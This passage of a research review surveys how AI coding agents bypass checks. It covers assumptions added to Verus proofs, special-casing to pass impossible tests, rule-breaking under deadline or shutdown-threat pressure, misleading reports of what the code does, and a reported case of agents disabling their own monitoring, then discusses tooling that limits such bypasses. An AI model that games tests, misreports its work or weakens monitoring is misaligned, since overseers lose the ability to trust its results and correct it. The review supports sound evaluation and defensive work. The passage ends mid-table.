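In another case the agents broke no rule. The program munkres assigns items in one group to items in another so that the total weight of the pairs is as small as possible, using a 409-line algorithm that is hard to reason about. Three of the four agents replaced it with a simple program that tries every possible assignment, and then proved all 19 specifications. None had proved more than 12 for the original. The new program always gives the right answer but would be far too slow to use, and the specifications didn't cover speed.

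### Added assumptions in Verus proofs

There is less evidence on how often agents add assumptions in Verus. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) calls them a common form of cheating, especially among smaller models, but gives no rate. Its checker compares the program before and after the model's edits and rejects the proof if the model has added keywords such as `assume`. It also checks that each function's specification matches the original, because models changed specifications even more often than they added assumptions.

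The researchers used verified programs to train further models and found that without this filter the models cheated more and more. This supports the premise that a model trained on visible success can learn to bypass checks. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) describes a similar problem in Lean, where a model trained by reinforcement learning produced nine kinds of fake proof that compiled.

Strelbytska and colleagues come closest to measuring a rate. They tested eleven models on two sets of Verus tasks. In the first set, 150 short programs, the models returned the whole file. In 5% of the attempts at tasks a model never solved, Verus accepted the final file only because the model had changed the code or specification. In the second set, the tasks were longer and the models could return only the proof, and the share was 0 to 1%. The restriction probably explains much of the difference, though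 the tasks also differed.

On the short programs, the share was 27% for GPT-5.6-terra and 2% for gpt-oss-120b, a much weaker model. Most of gpt-oss-120b's failed attempts ended in syntax errors, so it rarely produced a file that Verus would accept, and its lower share doesn't show that it is more honest.

A capable model can succeed even when assumptions are banned. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) told agents never to use `assume` and gave them a program that detects violations. Claude Opus 4.5 proved 797 of 849 tasks (94%) from real software, such as operating systems and storage systems, while o4-mini proved 17% with a similar setup. The agents could run the detector and correct their work before finishing, so these results don't show how often they tried an assumption first.

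### A skill for avoiding assumptions

A *skill* is a folder of instructions and examples that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Antoneac, Lucanu and Gavrilut (2026), in *Fewer Assumptions by Design*, wrote one for verifying doubly linked lists, in which each item records both its neighbors. It tells the agent to keep assumptions to a minimum and never to weaken a specification to make a proof easier. They report six runs:

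| How the list is stored | Model | `assume` statements | Axioms | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In an array | Codex 5.2 High | 46 | 0 | 10 |
| In an array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| In an array | Claude 4.8 Max | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| In an array | Claude 4.6 High | 18 | 1 | 20 |
| By Rust's standard library | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| In a slot map (a keyed store) | Claude 4.6 High | 0 | 8 | 10 |

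It is unclear whether the skill reduced assumptions. Every run used it, yet the number of `assume` statements ranged from 0 to 46, so the model and its effort setting seem to matter a great deal. Before writing the skill, the researchers worked with Claude on the array version and reduced the count from 75 to 11 over four rounds. But they were trying to prove a broader set of properties at that stage, so the 11 isn't comparable with the later zeros. A fair test would give the same model the same task with and without the skill.

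The zeros in the last two rows are also misleading. In those runs, the agent marked most or all of the functions that change the list as trusted, so Verus never checked their code. Antoneac and colleagues acknowledge that the standard-library proof can't reveal bugs in the list itself. The skill allows the agent to trust functions where Verus has poor support for the code, so the agent wasn't disobeying, but a reader who counted only `assume` statements would rank these proofs alongside the two complete ones. The count in the fourth row is misleading too, because its single axiom covers the program's central function, which links items together.

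### Prover, reviewer and gatekeeper

Strelbytska and colleagues don't rely on the agent to follow the rules. They translate descriptions of distributed systems into Verus from TLA+, a language that companies such as Amazon use for design. An agent then tries to prove a property of each system, for example that two machines never lead the same group at once.

They divide the work between two agents and a gatekeeper. The *prover* writes the proof and can run Verus any number of times. The *reviewer*, which starts without the prover's reasoning, reads the proof in stages and lists problems. The gatekeeper, a set of ordinary scripts, rejects any proof that alters the task or adds an assumption that wasn't in the original. A proof joins the main project only if it passes the gatekeeper's checks and the reviewer accepts it.

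The three run under separate accounts on the computer. The prover can request a merge but can't carry one out, and it can't change the signed record of past verdicts. Without this separation, a prover with full access to the machine could merge its own work.

*Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026) separates another pair of jobs, writing statements and proving them. One agent writes each statement before the proving agent sees the task, so the prover can't choose an easier statement.

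Strelbytska and colleagues translated the systems in two ways:

| Translation | Properties attempted | Proved |
|---|---|---|
| By fixed rules | 5,160 | 3,094 (60%) |
| By a language model | 500 | 492 (98%) |

The researchers chose those 500 properties from ones they had already proved in the other translation, so the 98% isn't a general success rate. They also didn't run the system without the reviewer or the gatekeeper, so we can't tell how much each contributed. In their separate test of eleven models, which had no reviewer, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol-pro proved all 40 of the longer tasks, so the strongest models may not need a reviewer for tasks known to be provable.

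There is good reason to review a proof in a new session. *QED* (2026) reports that a model reviewing a proof in the session that produced it tends to accept its own mistakes, although the same model still missed subtle ones in a separate session. A different model can be wrong too. In *Viva La Vida*, Xu, Zheng and Han (2026) studied agents working on an open mathematical problem without a proof checker, and one reviewing model approved three supposed solutions that another rejected. In Strelbytska and colleagues' system, Verus checks the logic, so a careless reviewer can't make an invalid proof pass. The reviewer's judgment matters most when the prover reports that no proof exists.

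### When the specification is wrong

Sometimes no proof exists because the specification is wrong. While preparing their benchmark, Ye and colleagues found 38 faulty specifications in 9 of the 43 programs. In one text-decoding program, one specification required the code to accept the character "=" and another required the code to reject it. No program can do both, so an agent without a way to report the conflict could only fail or cheat.

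But an agent could also use such a report to avoid a difficult proof. In terms of the decision rule, this bypass takes almost no effort and carries no risk if nobody checks the reports.

Ye and colleagues deal with this by requiring a formal proof that the specification is wrong. For the "=" conflict, that proof is very short. An agent can't meet this requirement with an unsupported complaint, though it may fail to prove a correct one. For 34 of the 38 faults, an agent supplied a valid proof. For three others, the agent's proof failed the axiom check and the researchers had to reconstruct it. They also reviewed every report by hand. The method detects only specifications that contradict each other or that the code can't meet. It misses a consistent specification that doesn't describe what the user wants, because there is no contradiction to prove.

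Strelbytska and colleagues let the prover write arguments to the reviewer, and they instruct the reviewer to be skeptical. In one run, the prover had to show that a group of machines never has two leaders in the same term. It wrote that the property was false and described a ten-step sequence of events that ended with two leaders. The reviewer retraced the sequence and found that the specification didn't allow the first step. The prover then proved the property in one more round.

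The prover had been wrong about the property, but the specification did contain a mistake. The mistake prevented any machine in a group of two or more from becoming a candidate, so the property was true only because the system could never elect a leader. The finished proof contained no added assumption and would have passed every automatic check, yet it showed almost nothing about how a working system would behave. The prover and reviewer found the mistake only because they had argued about whether the property was true.

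Strelbytska and colleagues say that their system still can't reliably distinguish a false statement from one that is too hard to prove. An agent therefore also needs a way to stop without claiming that the specification is wrong. On one task set by Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 used more than $500 of computing, failed to prove the main property, and said so. If a grader scores that admission no higher than a false report of a faulty specification, the agent loses nothing by making the false report.

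## What pressure to finish does to agents' behaviour

If developers' behaviour predicts agents' behaviour, agents under pressure to finish should bypass more checks for convenience. No published experiment appears to have compared how many `any` types or suppressions agents write with and without pressure. Researchers have instead counted how often agents take a different shortcut, which is making their program pass a test that is wrong.

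### Kinds of pressure

*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (Jiang and Tang, 2026) groups the sources of pressure into scarce resources such as time and money, obstacles such as failing tools, and users who stress how much depends on the result. Other researchers have added a fourth source, threats to the agent itself. The last column of the table is a rough judgment, not a measurement.

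| Pressure | What the agent faces | In ordinary programming work |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | A deadline, with emphasis on the cost of missing it | Common |
| Repeated failure | Failing tests, or a message that earlier attempts failed and drew criticism | Failing tests are constant, such messages less so |
| Unreliable tools | Commands that return errors or partial results | Common |
| Threat | A message that the agent faces shutdown | Rare |
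| Impossible task | Requirements that no program can meet together | Occasional |

Impossible tasks can arise by accident. Ye and colleagues found unachievable specifications while preparing their proof benchmark, and people often write tests with the wrong expected answer.

Seeing tests fail repeatedly may also affect an agent differently from reading about past failures, because the agent learns something about its program from a failed test but mainly learns from the reading that somebody is dissatisfied.

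### Tests that no correct program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, got around this by making honest success impossible. They took two existing sets of programming tasks and had a language model alter the tests in one of two ways. In the shop's program, the alterations might look like this:

```
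Specification:        total(prices) returns the sum of the prices

One wrong test:       total([5, 8, 12]) must be 26

Contradictory tests:  total([5, 8, 12]) must be 25
                      total([5, 8, 12]) must be 26
```

The correct total is 25, so an agent can pass the wrong test only by editing the test or breaking the specification. One way to break the specification is *special-casing*, which here means returning 26 for this exact list and adding up every other list correctly. Zhong and colleagues count any pass on an impossible task as cheating.

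The benchmark has 103 short problems and 349 tasks from real software projects, each with both kinds of alteration. In 2025, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the project tasks with one wrong test, but on only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong test. The team had already tuned its instructions to discourage cheating. Looser wording gave higher rates, as the results for contradictory tests show:

| | Looser instructions | Strict instructions | Strict, with an option to stop and flag the task |
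|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, short problems | 92% | 1% | – |
| o3, short problems | Over 85% | 33% | – |
| GPT-5, project tasks | 66% | 54% | 9% |
| o3, project tasks | – | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, project tasks | 55% | 50% | A much smaller drop than for GPT-5 and o3 |

The loosest version of the instructions required agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible. The strictest required them to stop and explain if they found a flawed test. An agent that passes all the tests under the loosest version has violated the specification, but it has also followed one of two conflicting instructions, so "cheating" may be too harsh a word in that case.

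When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after seeing which tests had failed, the average cheating rate on project tasks with contradictory tests rose from 33% to 38%. This small increase doesn't necessarily mean that failure made agents more willing to cheat, because more submissions also give an agent more chances to find a cheat that works.

Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones. The researchers point out that in a complicated project, even a shortcut may require an agent to understand a lot of code. In terms of the decision rule, the effort of bypassing a check may rise along with the effort of fixing the problem.

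### Later models

Ghosh (2026), in *Truthgate*, ran the short problems again in November with three recent Claude models:

| Model | Cheated, one wrong test | Cheated, contradictory tests |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39 of 90 (43%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 of 90 (6%) | 0 of 90 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2 of 60 (3%) | 0 of 60 |

All the cheats were special cases, and one special case can't satisfy two tests that require different answers. Sonnet's cheating rate was 43%, far higher than GPT-5's 2.9% on the same kind of problem, but the tools and the number of submissions differed, so the difference isn't evidence that newer models cheat more.

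Repeated failure did not seem to push agents into cheating in Ghosh's experiment. Ghosh examined 55 cheats, nine of them from runs in which the agent knew that an AI reviewer would read the transcript. In 16 cases, the agent wrote the special case into its first version of the program, before running any test. The number of consecutive test failures distinguished cheats from honest runs no better than chance (0.517 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). The agents apparently read the test file, noticed the wrong answer in it and coded around it. However, Ghosh planned this analysis after the experiment, and 47 of the 55 cheats were Sonnet's.

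Other tests find cheating in 2026 models. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's own evaluations, gives a cheating rate of 37.5% for Claude Mythos Preview on impossible coding problems, or 20% when the prompt discouraged cheating. METR (2026), a research organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, had trouble producing a figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The model has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a person about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, or over 270 hours if it counts as success. Excluding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the longer tasks.

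METR adds that the exact wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats. According to The Decoder, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that tests AI models) concluded that training techniques substantially affect cheating in its cybersecurity tests, and that capability alone doesn't explain it.

### Criticism, threats and an auditor

Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, varied the pressure directly. Their October study used 20 small Python tasks, each with a specification, four correct tests and one wrong one. One wrong test required the factorial of 5 to be 100, when it is 120. Agents were told to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that a task would be accepted when all tests passed.

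Five models attempted each of 20 tasks under three levels of pressure: none, repeated failure with criticism, and a threat of shutdown. In half the episodes, the agent also read a *guardian cue*, a note that a human auditor would review every change to a file. This made 120 episodes per model and 600 in total. Two more models later went through the same 120 episodes.

| Model | Cheated, of 120 | Without the guardian cue | With the cue |
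|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 103 (86%) | 97% | 75% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 83 (69%) | 68% | 70% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78 (65%) | 67% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash (added later) | 120 (100%) | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 (added later) | 83 (69%) | 95% | 43% |

OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6 Sol, drew about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misbehavior in a simulation of over 54,000 internal coding tasks.

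Among the three original models that cheated at all, the rate depended on the kind of pressure:

| Pressure | Episodes with cheating |
|---|---|
| None | 68% |
| Repeated failure and criticism | 86% |
| Threat of shutdown | 67% |

The evidence for an effect of pressure is weaker than this table suggests. Ozer and Nti had committed in advance to a single test that combined criticism with the threat. It gave a p-value of 0.046, which rose to 0.093 after a correction for testing several hypotheses, above the usual limit of 0.05. They separated the two kinds of pressure only after seeing the results. The effect of criticism alone is large enough to deserve a new study, but it could be due to chance, because large effects eventually appear when researchers look at enough subgroups.

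The finding also seems to conflict with Ghosh's finding that actual failures made no difference. One possible reason is that an agent can learn how much its operator cares about passing from criticism but not from a failed test. Another is that Ghosh tested only Claude models, and neither Claude model in Ozer and Nti's experiment cheated under any pressure.

Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 43% of Ghosh's problems that had one wrong test, but in none of these 120 episodes. The October tasks were much simpler, which made the wrong test more obvious. Agents could also mention the wrong test in a report, whereas Ghosh's sessions ended as soon as the program passed. Whatever the reason for the gap, a model's cheating rate evidently varies between setups.

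The guardian cue also had mixed effects, and its overall effect was again not statistically significant after correction. It greatly reduced cheating by Kimi K3 and somewhat reduced it by GPT-5.6 Sol. With the cue, DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned possible detection in 53% of its cheating episodes, up from 18%, and Qwen's did in 62%, up from 17%, but neither model cheated noticeably less. Under the decision rule, a higher chance of detection should discourage bypasses, but it apparently influences only some models.

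Models' answers about what they would do were a poor guide to what they did. In a separate part of the study, each model responded to 200 written dilemmas, in which one of the shortcuts was to mark a failing test as skipped. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 never chose a shortcut. Some models did when they played a character with human impulses, and a threat of shutdown raised DeepSeek's rate in that role from 25% to 65%. But when DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote code, the same kind of threat did not change their combined rate.

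### Did agents disclose the conflict?

In 97% of the cheating episodes, the agent recognized in its reasoning that the test contradicted the specification. The agents' reports to the user then varied greatly between models. Two language models judged these reports, and the table gives the share of each model's cheating episodes on which both judges agreed.

| Model | Explained the conflict clearly | Disclosed it at least partly | Described the code as following the specification |
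|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 18% | 61% | 15% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 36% | 60% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 29% | 59% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0% | 14% | 53% |
| Kimi K3 | 84% | 100% | 0% |

The Claude models, which didn't cheat, reported the faulty test in 238 of 240 episodes. Kimi K3 cheated exactly as often as Qwen but was far more open about it. How often a model cheats and how honestly it reports therefore need to be measured separately.

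The partial disclosures would be easy to miss. In one task, a test wrongly required 100°C to convert to 210°F instead of 212°F. GPT-5.6 Sol special-cased that temperature and reported that it had included "the repository's expected 100°C compatibility value", which a hurried reviewer could take for a feature.

Agents may be more open about cheating when asked. After each of the 55 cheats in the experiment, Ghosh asked the same model for a final report on what it had changed and why, including anything the user should know. It named the special case every time. Before that request, agents had mentioned it in only 2 of the 55 cases, both involving Haiku. Sonnet and Opus mostly wrote no visible text while working, so they may not have been trying to hide anything. The request is easy to add, though Ozer and Nti's results suggest that a report from another company's model may be less candid.

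### Ranking the specification above the tests

The October instructions didn't make clear whether the specification or the tests took priority, so Ozer and Nti ran a follow-up. They tested all seven models with and without repeated failure, and left out the guardian cue. They also added instructions that the specification takes priority, that the agent should leave a contradictory test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable.

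No agent cheated in any of the 280 episodes, and pressure no longer had any effect. In 279 episodes, the agent left the wrong test failing and reported it. The five models that had cheated earlier had done so in 88% of the matching episodes. These models could therefore all handle the conflict honestly, and much of their earlier cheating depended on instructions that did not say what took priority. The phrase "Accepted when all tests pass" resembles the goal that led agents in the Bun port to write stubs.

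Ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, however. In about a third of cheating episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, hardcoding or cheating, which would be odd if it sincerely believed the tests came first. That belief also wouldn't explain why some agents cheated less when they expected an auditor, or why some described their code as following the specification. And GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of project tasks under Zhong and colleagues' strict instructions, which told agents not to fit their code to flawed tests. Ranking the instructions may work better on newer models, or it may work best on small functions where the right action is obvious.

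The added instruction settled the priority, but it also reduced the pressure to finish by making an honest report acceptable even if the task was unfinished. So the follow-up can't show whether agents responded to the clearer ranking or to the lower pressure. Researchers could separate the two by testing one instruction that only ranks the specification first and another that only says a report is acceptable.

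Agents also misread instructions in real work. OpenAI reported in October that its agents had interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026).

### Does pressure make rules negotiable?

Jiang and Tang argue instead that under pressure, capable agents start to treat a firm rule as negotiable and construct reasons for breaking it. Their March 2026 study used 1,000 tasks, which involved planning trips, using websites, calling online services and giving medical advice. Each agent had rules to follow, such as a budget or a ban on flights.

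The table shows the average share of rules that agents followed. This differs from the share of tasks without a violation, because an agent can break one rule in a task and follow five others. An agent "reached the goal" if it did what the user wanted, even by breaking a rule, or if it correctly explained that the task was impossible.

| Model | Rules met, low pressure | Rules met, high pressure | Goal reached, low pressure | Goal reached, high pressure |
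|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55% | 61% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69% | 47% | 66% | 59% |
| Llama-3-70B | 43% | 40% | 48% | 50% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46% | 33% | 12% | 12% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% | 32% | 13% | 9% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure. Jiang and Tang conclude that agents strategically sacrifice safety to succeed, but only GPT-4o and Llama reached more goals. The other three broke more rules without reaching more goals, which looks more like struggling with a harder task. All five models are also much less capable than current ones.

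In the clearest example of a renegotiated rule, an agent has to get a traveler to Tokyo by 9:00, but a firm rule forbids flying and the fastest train arrives five hours late. When the request stressed urgency, the agent reasoned that it had tried every train and should book a flight as an exception. It also found no suitable train when the request didn't stress urgency, but then it refused to break the rule.

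A simpler explanation is that the instructions conflict, so the agent has to break one of them. The Tokyo example counts against this, because the instructions conflicted in both episodes and only the urgency changed. But it is a single pair of episodes, and a user who stresses the deadline is also telling the agent which instruction matters more.

Jiang and Tang also had GPT-4o score, from 0 to 5, how far each agent's reasoning justified breaking a rule. Human judges agreed with 92% of a sample of its scores. GPT-4o's own reasoning averaged 4.6 and Qwen3-8B's 1.6. Some agents therefore justify their violations at length, but the paper doesn't establish whether pressure makes them do so, because it gives each model one score instead of separate ones for low and high pressure.

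The study's best test of the two explanations is an experiment that hid the pressure from the model when it planned the task. One call to the model condensed the user's request and the tools' error messages into a neutral summary, and a second call planned from that summary alone. If urgency and frustration were causing agents to break the rules, they should have gone back to following them.

| Model | Fall in rules met under high pressure | Recovered with the neutral summary |
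|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22 points | 9 points |
| Qwen3-32B | 13 points | 3 points |
| GPT-4o | 17 points | 2 points |

Most of the fall remained, especially for GPT-4o. Urgency therefore seems to explain part of the fall, and the conflict between goal and rule may well explain more. The researchers created pressure partly by choosing goals that clashed with the rules, and a neutral summary doesn't remove that clash.

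Stating the rules more prominently and repeating them didn't reliably help. Under high pressure, the share of rules met rose from 33% to 41% for Qwen3-32B but fell from 55% to 51% for GPT-4o. Ozer and Nti's added instruction covered what to do when an agent can't reach the goal within the rules, which repeating the rules doesn't. That may be why it worked so much better, though the models and tasks were also very different.

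### From forbidden shortcuts to permitted ones

An escape hatch differs from the shortcuts in these experiments in two ways. The agents were told not to edit the tests or depart from the specification, whereas `any` and suppression comments are allowed unless a team bans them. The impossible tasks also had no honest solution, while a bypass used for convenience replaces checked code that would have worked.

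Agents could bypass checks much more often when they are permitted to than these results suggest. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the specification in all 120 of its October episodes, but an agent that reliably obeys a rule may still use `any` freely where no rule forbids it. Pressure could also have less effect when bypasses are permitted, because an agent that already uses `any` whenever it is convenient can't use it much more.

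These results are harder to apply to convenience bypasses, because an agent with an impossible task can only cheat or admit failure. Agents sometimes take shortcuts even when they could succeed honestly. Zhong and colleagues read some transcripts that a monitoring model had flagged on the original, solvable tasks, and most showed attempts to cheat. But they don't say how often agents cheated on these tasks or whether pressure made it more common.

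The closest match is a necessary suppression, such as when an agent suppresses a type error because it isn't allowed to edit the file causing it. The October follow-up suggests that developers could prevent many suppressions by telling such an agent that it may leave the error and report it.

Researchers could test the prediction directly by giving agents TypeScript tasks in which `any` is permitted, some that need it and some that don't. They would vary the number of failed attempts, the criticism and the deadline separately, and count how often the agents used `any` in each kind of task.

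## Defaults that limit the loss of checking

Clear instructions stopped agents from cheating in the October follow-up, but they work only if the agent follows them. A team can also change its tools so that an agent that ignores or forgets an instruction can't easily bypass a check. Under the decision rule, some of these changes make a bypass harder, and others raise the chance that someone notices it.

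### Making a bypass unavailable

Rust's compiler has an optional warning about unsafe code, and a team can set it to one of four main levels:

| Level | Effect of an unsafe block | Can a line further down permit it again? |
|---|---|---|
| `allow` (the default) | None | – |
| `warn` | The program builds with a warning | Yes |
| `deny` | The program doesn't build | Yes |
| `forbid` | The program doesn't build | No |

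A programmer can override `deny` for a single function by writing `#[allow(unsafe_code)]` above it, but under `forbid` that line causes an error. A program that calls a C library can't use `forbid` everywhere, but its developers can put those calls in one small crate and forbid unsafe code in the others.

`forbid` is usually set at the top of the crate's main file or in its configuration, so an agent that can edit those files can delete the setting and build unsafe code. To prevent this, a gatekeeper can itself build the submitted code and pass `forbid` to the compiler as a command-line option, which no line in the code can override. The gatekeeper for Verus proofs likewise ran under an account that the proving agent couldn't control.

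Even an enforced `forbid` covers only the project's own code, because Rust's build tool turns off these warnings in downloaded packages. An agent could therefore add a package that performs the unsafe operation. That may be a good solution if the package is a well-tested wrapper, but the finished program would still contain unsafe code.

### Closing the silent routes

TypeScript's strict settings, now on by default, report many of the places where the compiler would otherwise silently use `any`. They don't object when a programmer writes `any`. A separate lint rule, `no-explicit-any`, does that, but a team has to install a linter to use it. Neither catches everything:

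| Code | Strict settings | `no-explicit-any` |
|---|---|---|
| `function total(p)` | Error | No report |
| `function total(p: any)` | No report | Error |
| `const order = JSON.parse(text)` | No report | No report |
| `price as unknown as number` | No report | No report |

A team needs both of the first two rows. With only the strict settings, an agent can remove the error on `function total(p)` by typing `: any`, which leaves `p` still unchecked. Python's mypy has the same gap, because its strict mode requires annotations on functions but accepts `Any` as one.

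In the third row, a library function that reads data from text returns `any`, so `any` enters the program without anyone on the project writing it. A stricter group of lint rules, whose names begin with `no-unsafe`, reports such values when the program uses them. The fourth row is the double assertion described earlier, which contains no `any`.

The strict settings would also have missed the shop's wrong bill of 58, because they allow an explicit `any` and every `any` that the compiler derives from it. `no-explicit-any` would have reported the explicit one.

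Banning `any` is easier to justify because TypeScript has a safer alternative, `unknown`. A variable of type `unknown` can hold any value, but the checker rejects almost every use of it until the program has tested what it contains. An agent that doesn't know the type of some incoming data can therefore declare it `unknown` and keep the checking, without first working out a precise type.

### Narrow, explained and temporary

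Some bypasses are necessary, so a team may prefer to limit them rather than ban them. The simplest limit is to suppress warnings one line at a time, which would have left the new warnings visible in the test file described earlier. Many tools also let developers name the warning they want to silence, so that the comment doesn't hide others on the same line. TypeScript's own suppression comments can't be limited to a specific error, so they hide every type error on the next line.

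A team can also require a reason for each suppression. One TypeScript lint rule rejects suppression comments without a description, and Rust's suppressions can include a reason. thailint's *Lazy Ignores Linter* describes a stricter tool, designed for AI-written code, that requires every suppression to have a matching entry with a justification at the top of the file. The tool also reports entries that no longer match any suppression.

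These tools can check that a reason exists, but not that it is true. thailint's requirement that a human approve each entry is still only a written instruction to the agent. The tool cannot check who approved an entry, and its example error message shows the agent exactly what to write. It also matches entries by rule and file, so one entry can cover many later suppressions of the same rule. A required reason mostly helps by giving reviewers something to judge, as when Bun's reviewers rejected workarounds that needed a long defense.

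A programmer can make a suppression temporary by using one that fails when it is no longer needed. TypeScript's `@ts-expect-error` hides an error on the next line, as `@ts-ignore` does, but causes an error if there is none to hide. Rust's `expect` works similarly, though it gives only a warning by default. Pohle had agents use `@ts-expect-error` when they added types to old programs, so that the checker would flag the leftover comment after a later repair. The comment can still outlast its reason if a different error appears on the same line, because it hides any error there, not only the one the programmer expected.

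### Which tools report useless suppressions?

Hu and colleagues write that Pylint seems to be the only analyzer with an option to report useless suppressions, and they name mypy among those without one. This is wrong. Several common tools have such a feature:

| Tool | Reports suppressions that hide nothing? | On by default? |
|---|---|---|
| Pylint | Yes | No |
| mypy | Yes (`warn_unused_ignores`) | Only in strict mode |
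| ESLint, a JavaScript linter | Yes | Yes, as a warning, since version 9 |
| TypeScript | Only for `@ts-expect-error` | Yes |

The options in mypy and ESLint predate the study by years. ESLint can also delete the useless comments automatically, though Hu and colleagues say they knew of no tool that did this.

The mistake doesn't affect their finding that half of the suppressions in ten Python projects were useless, since those projects used Pylint. But it weakens the researchers' call for new tools, because many teams could switch on a feature they already have. A comparison of projects that use ESLint's old and new defaults could show how much the default matters, but none seems to exist.

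A report of useless suppressions doesn't show which findings the others hide. *Where AI Vulnerability Discovery Harnesses Go Quiet* (2026) examined tools that use AI to look for vulnerabilities, including one from Cisco that runs the scanner Semgrep. If a dangerous line ends with the comment `# nosemgrep`, Cisco's tool reports neither the danger nor how many findings such comments have hidden. Another tool, raptor, runs Semgrep with an option that makes it ignore these comments. A gatekeeper could run a check with and without suppressions and show reviewers the difference.

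### Stopping growth without fixing old code

A team that turns on a strict rule in an old project may get hundreds of errors on the first day. ESLint's *Introducing bulk suppressions* presented a way around this in April 2025. One command records the existing violations in a file, and the team then treats the rule as an error. This is the entry for a file with five uses of `any`:

```
"src/prices.ts": {
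  "@typescript-eslint/no-explicit-any": { "count": 5 }
}
```

The next time ESLint runs, it compares the number of violations with the record:

| Recorded | Found now | ESLint's report |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | Nothing |
| 5 | 6 | All six violations |
| 5 | 3 | A warning that the record is out of date |

It reports all six in the second case because the record contains only a count, which doesn't show which one is new. For the same reason, an agent can replace one old `any` in a file with a new one elsewhere in it without causing an error. In the third case, the file can gain two more violations without an error until someone runs another command to update the record, so the team should update the record whenever the count falls.

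This approach limits the number of old violations in each file, but it doesn't make anyone fix them. It also has the same weakness as `forbid`. The command that creates the record can also add new violations to it, so an agent that can run the command and submit the changed file can hide any error. A gatekeeper can prevent this by comparing the submitted record with the one in the main project and rejecting any increase in the counts.

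### Protecting chosen rules

Some warnings are much more dangerous to silence than others. *Suppressions of Suppressions* (Abramov, 2025) describes a lint rule at Facebook that reported attempts to suppress certain other rules. The teams that configured the linter could choose which rules to protect, such as those whose violation might bring down the site. A similar rule is publicly available for ESLint.

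A developer can suppress this rule too. Abramov doesn't think a technical fix can fully solve that, and relies on code review. But double suppressions are easy to search for, so a team can automatically open a ticket for each one, or block the change until a central team approves it.

Abramov opposes a ban on all suppressions, because they help when a rule is wrong or when developers are migrating code written before the rule existed. Protecting only a short list of rules lets developers keep suppressing the others in those cases. Reviewers who can't examine every bypass can also use the list to decide which ones to read first.

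### Written rules and enforced rules

Many teams instead write their rules in a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which coding agents usually load at the start of a session. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested how reliably agents follow these files, using a rule that any agent can understand: every new or changed function must start with the comment `// @tracked`. Agents never added the comment without the instruction file, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 added it to 60 to 68% of functions with the file in the main comparisons.

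Making the file shorter or moving the rule to the top had no detectable effect on compliance, which depended much more on the task. Compliance was over 80% when the agent had to write only one or two functions, but 45% when it reorganized existing code. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, though unevenly, and McMillan noticed this pattern only after collecting the data. Claude Opus 4.7 complied in about 82% of functions, but it ran on a newer version of the agent software, so the improvement may not come from the model alone.

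In real projects, compliance is similar on average but varies greatly between rules. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, wrote scripts to check whether agents' commits followed the rules in these files. They could test 2,053 rules:

| Followed in | Share of rules |
|---|---|
| Every relevant commit | 54% |
| Some | 8% |
| None | 37% |

Average compliance was 60%. The split is partly due to limited data, since a quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit, but it remained when the researchers counted only rules with at least five. A team that finds its agents follow a few rules therefore learns little about whether they follow the others.

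The 60% is approximate. The researchers inspected 94 of their scripts and found that 27 didn't measure the rule correctly. Some required an exact name that the file had given only as an example, which makes compliance look too low. Others could pass a commit without any evidence that the agent had followed the rule. The study also left out rules such as "run the linter", because a commit doesn't show whether the agent obeyed them.

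*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) concludes that agents follow these files well. Agents used the Python tool uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. This finding may not extend to an instruction not to suppress warnings, because using a tool named in the file helps an agent do the task, while that instruction takes away an easy way to finish it.

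Some evidence suggests that agents are worse at following rules that require restraint than rules that add a step. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) tested four agents on open-source projects' policies about AI contributions. The agents sometimes followed rules that added a step, such as disclosing the use of AI. Without extra prompting, none ever followed a rule that required refusing the task or handing it to a person. However, the agents opened the policy file in only 12 of 347 runs, so they mostly broke rules they hadn't read.

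*ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) contains the most direct comparison of written and enforced rules. Its system turns each written rule into a program that checks the agent's code or blocks a forbidden command. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message and can try again, for up to five rounds. All the agents in the experiment had an AGENTS.md file and attempted the same 300 bug fixes in Python projects.

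| | Final code broke no rule | Bugs fixed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGENTS.md only | 67% | 53% | 5.5 minutes |
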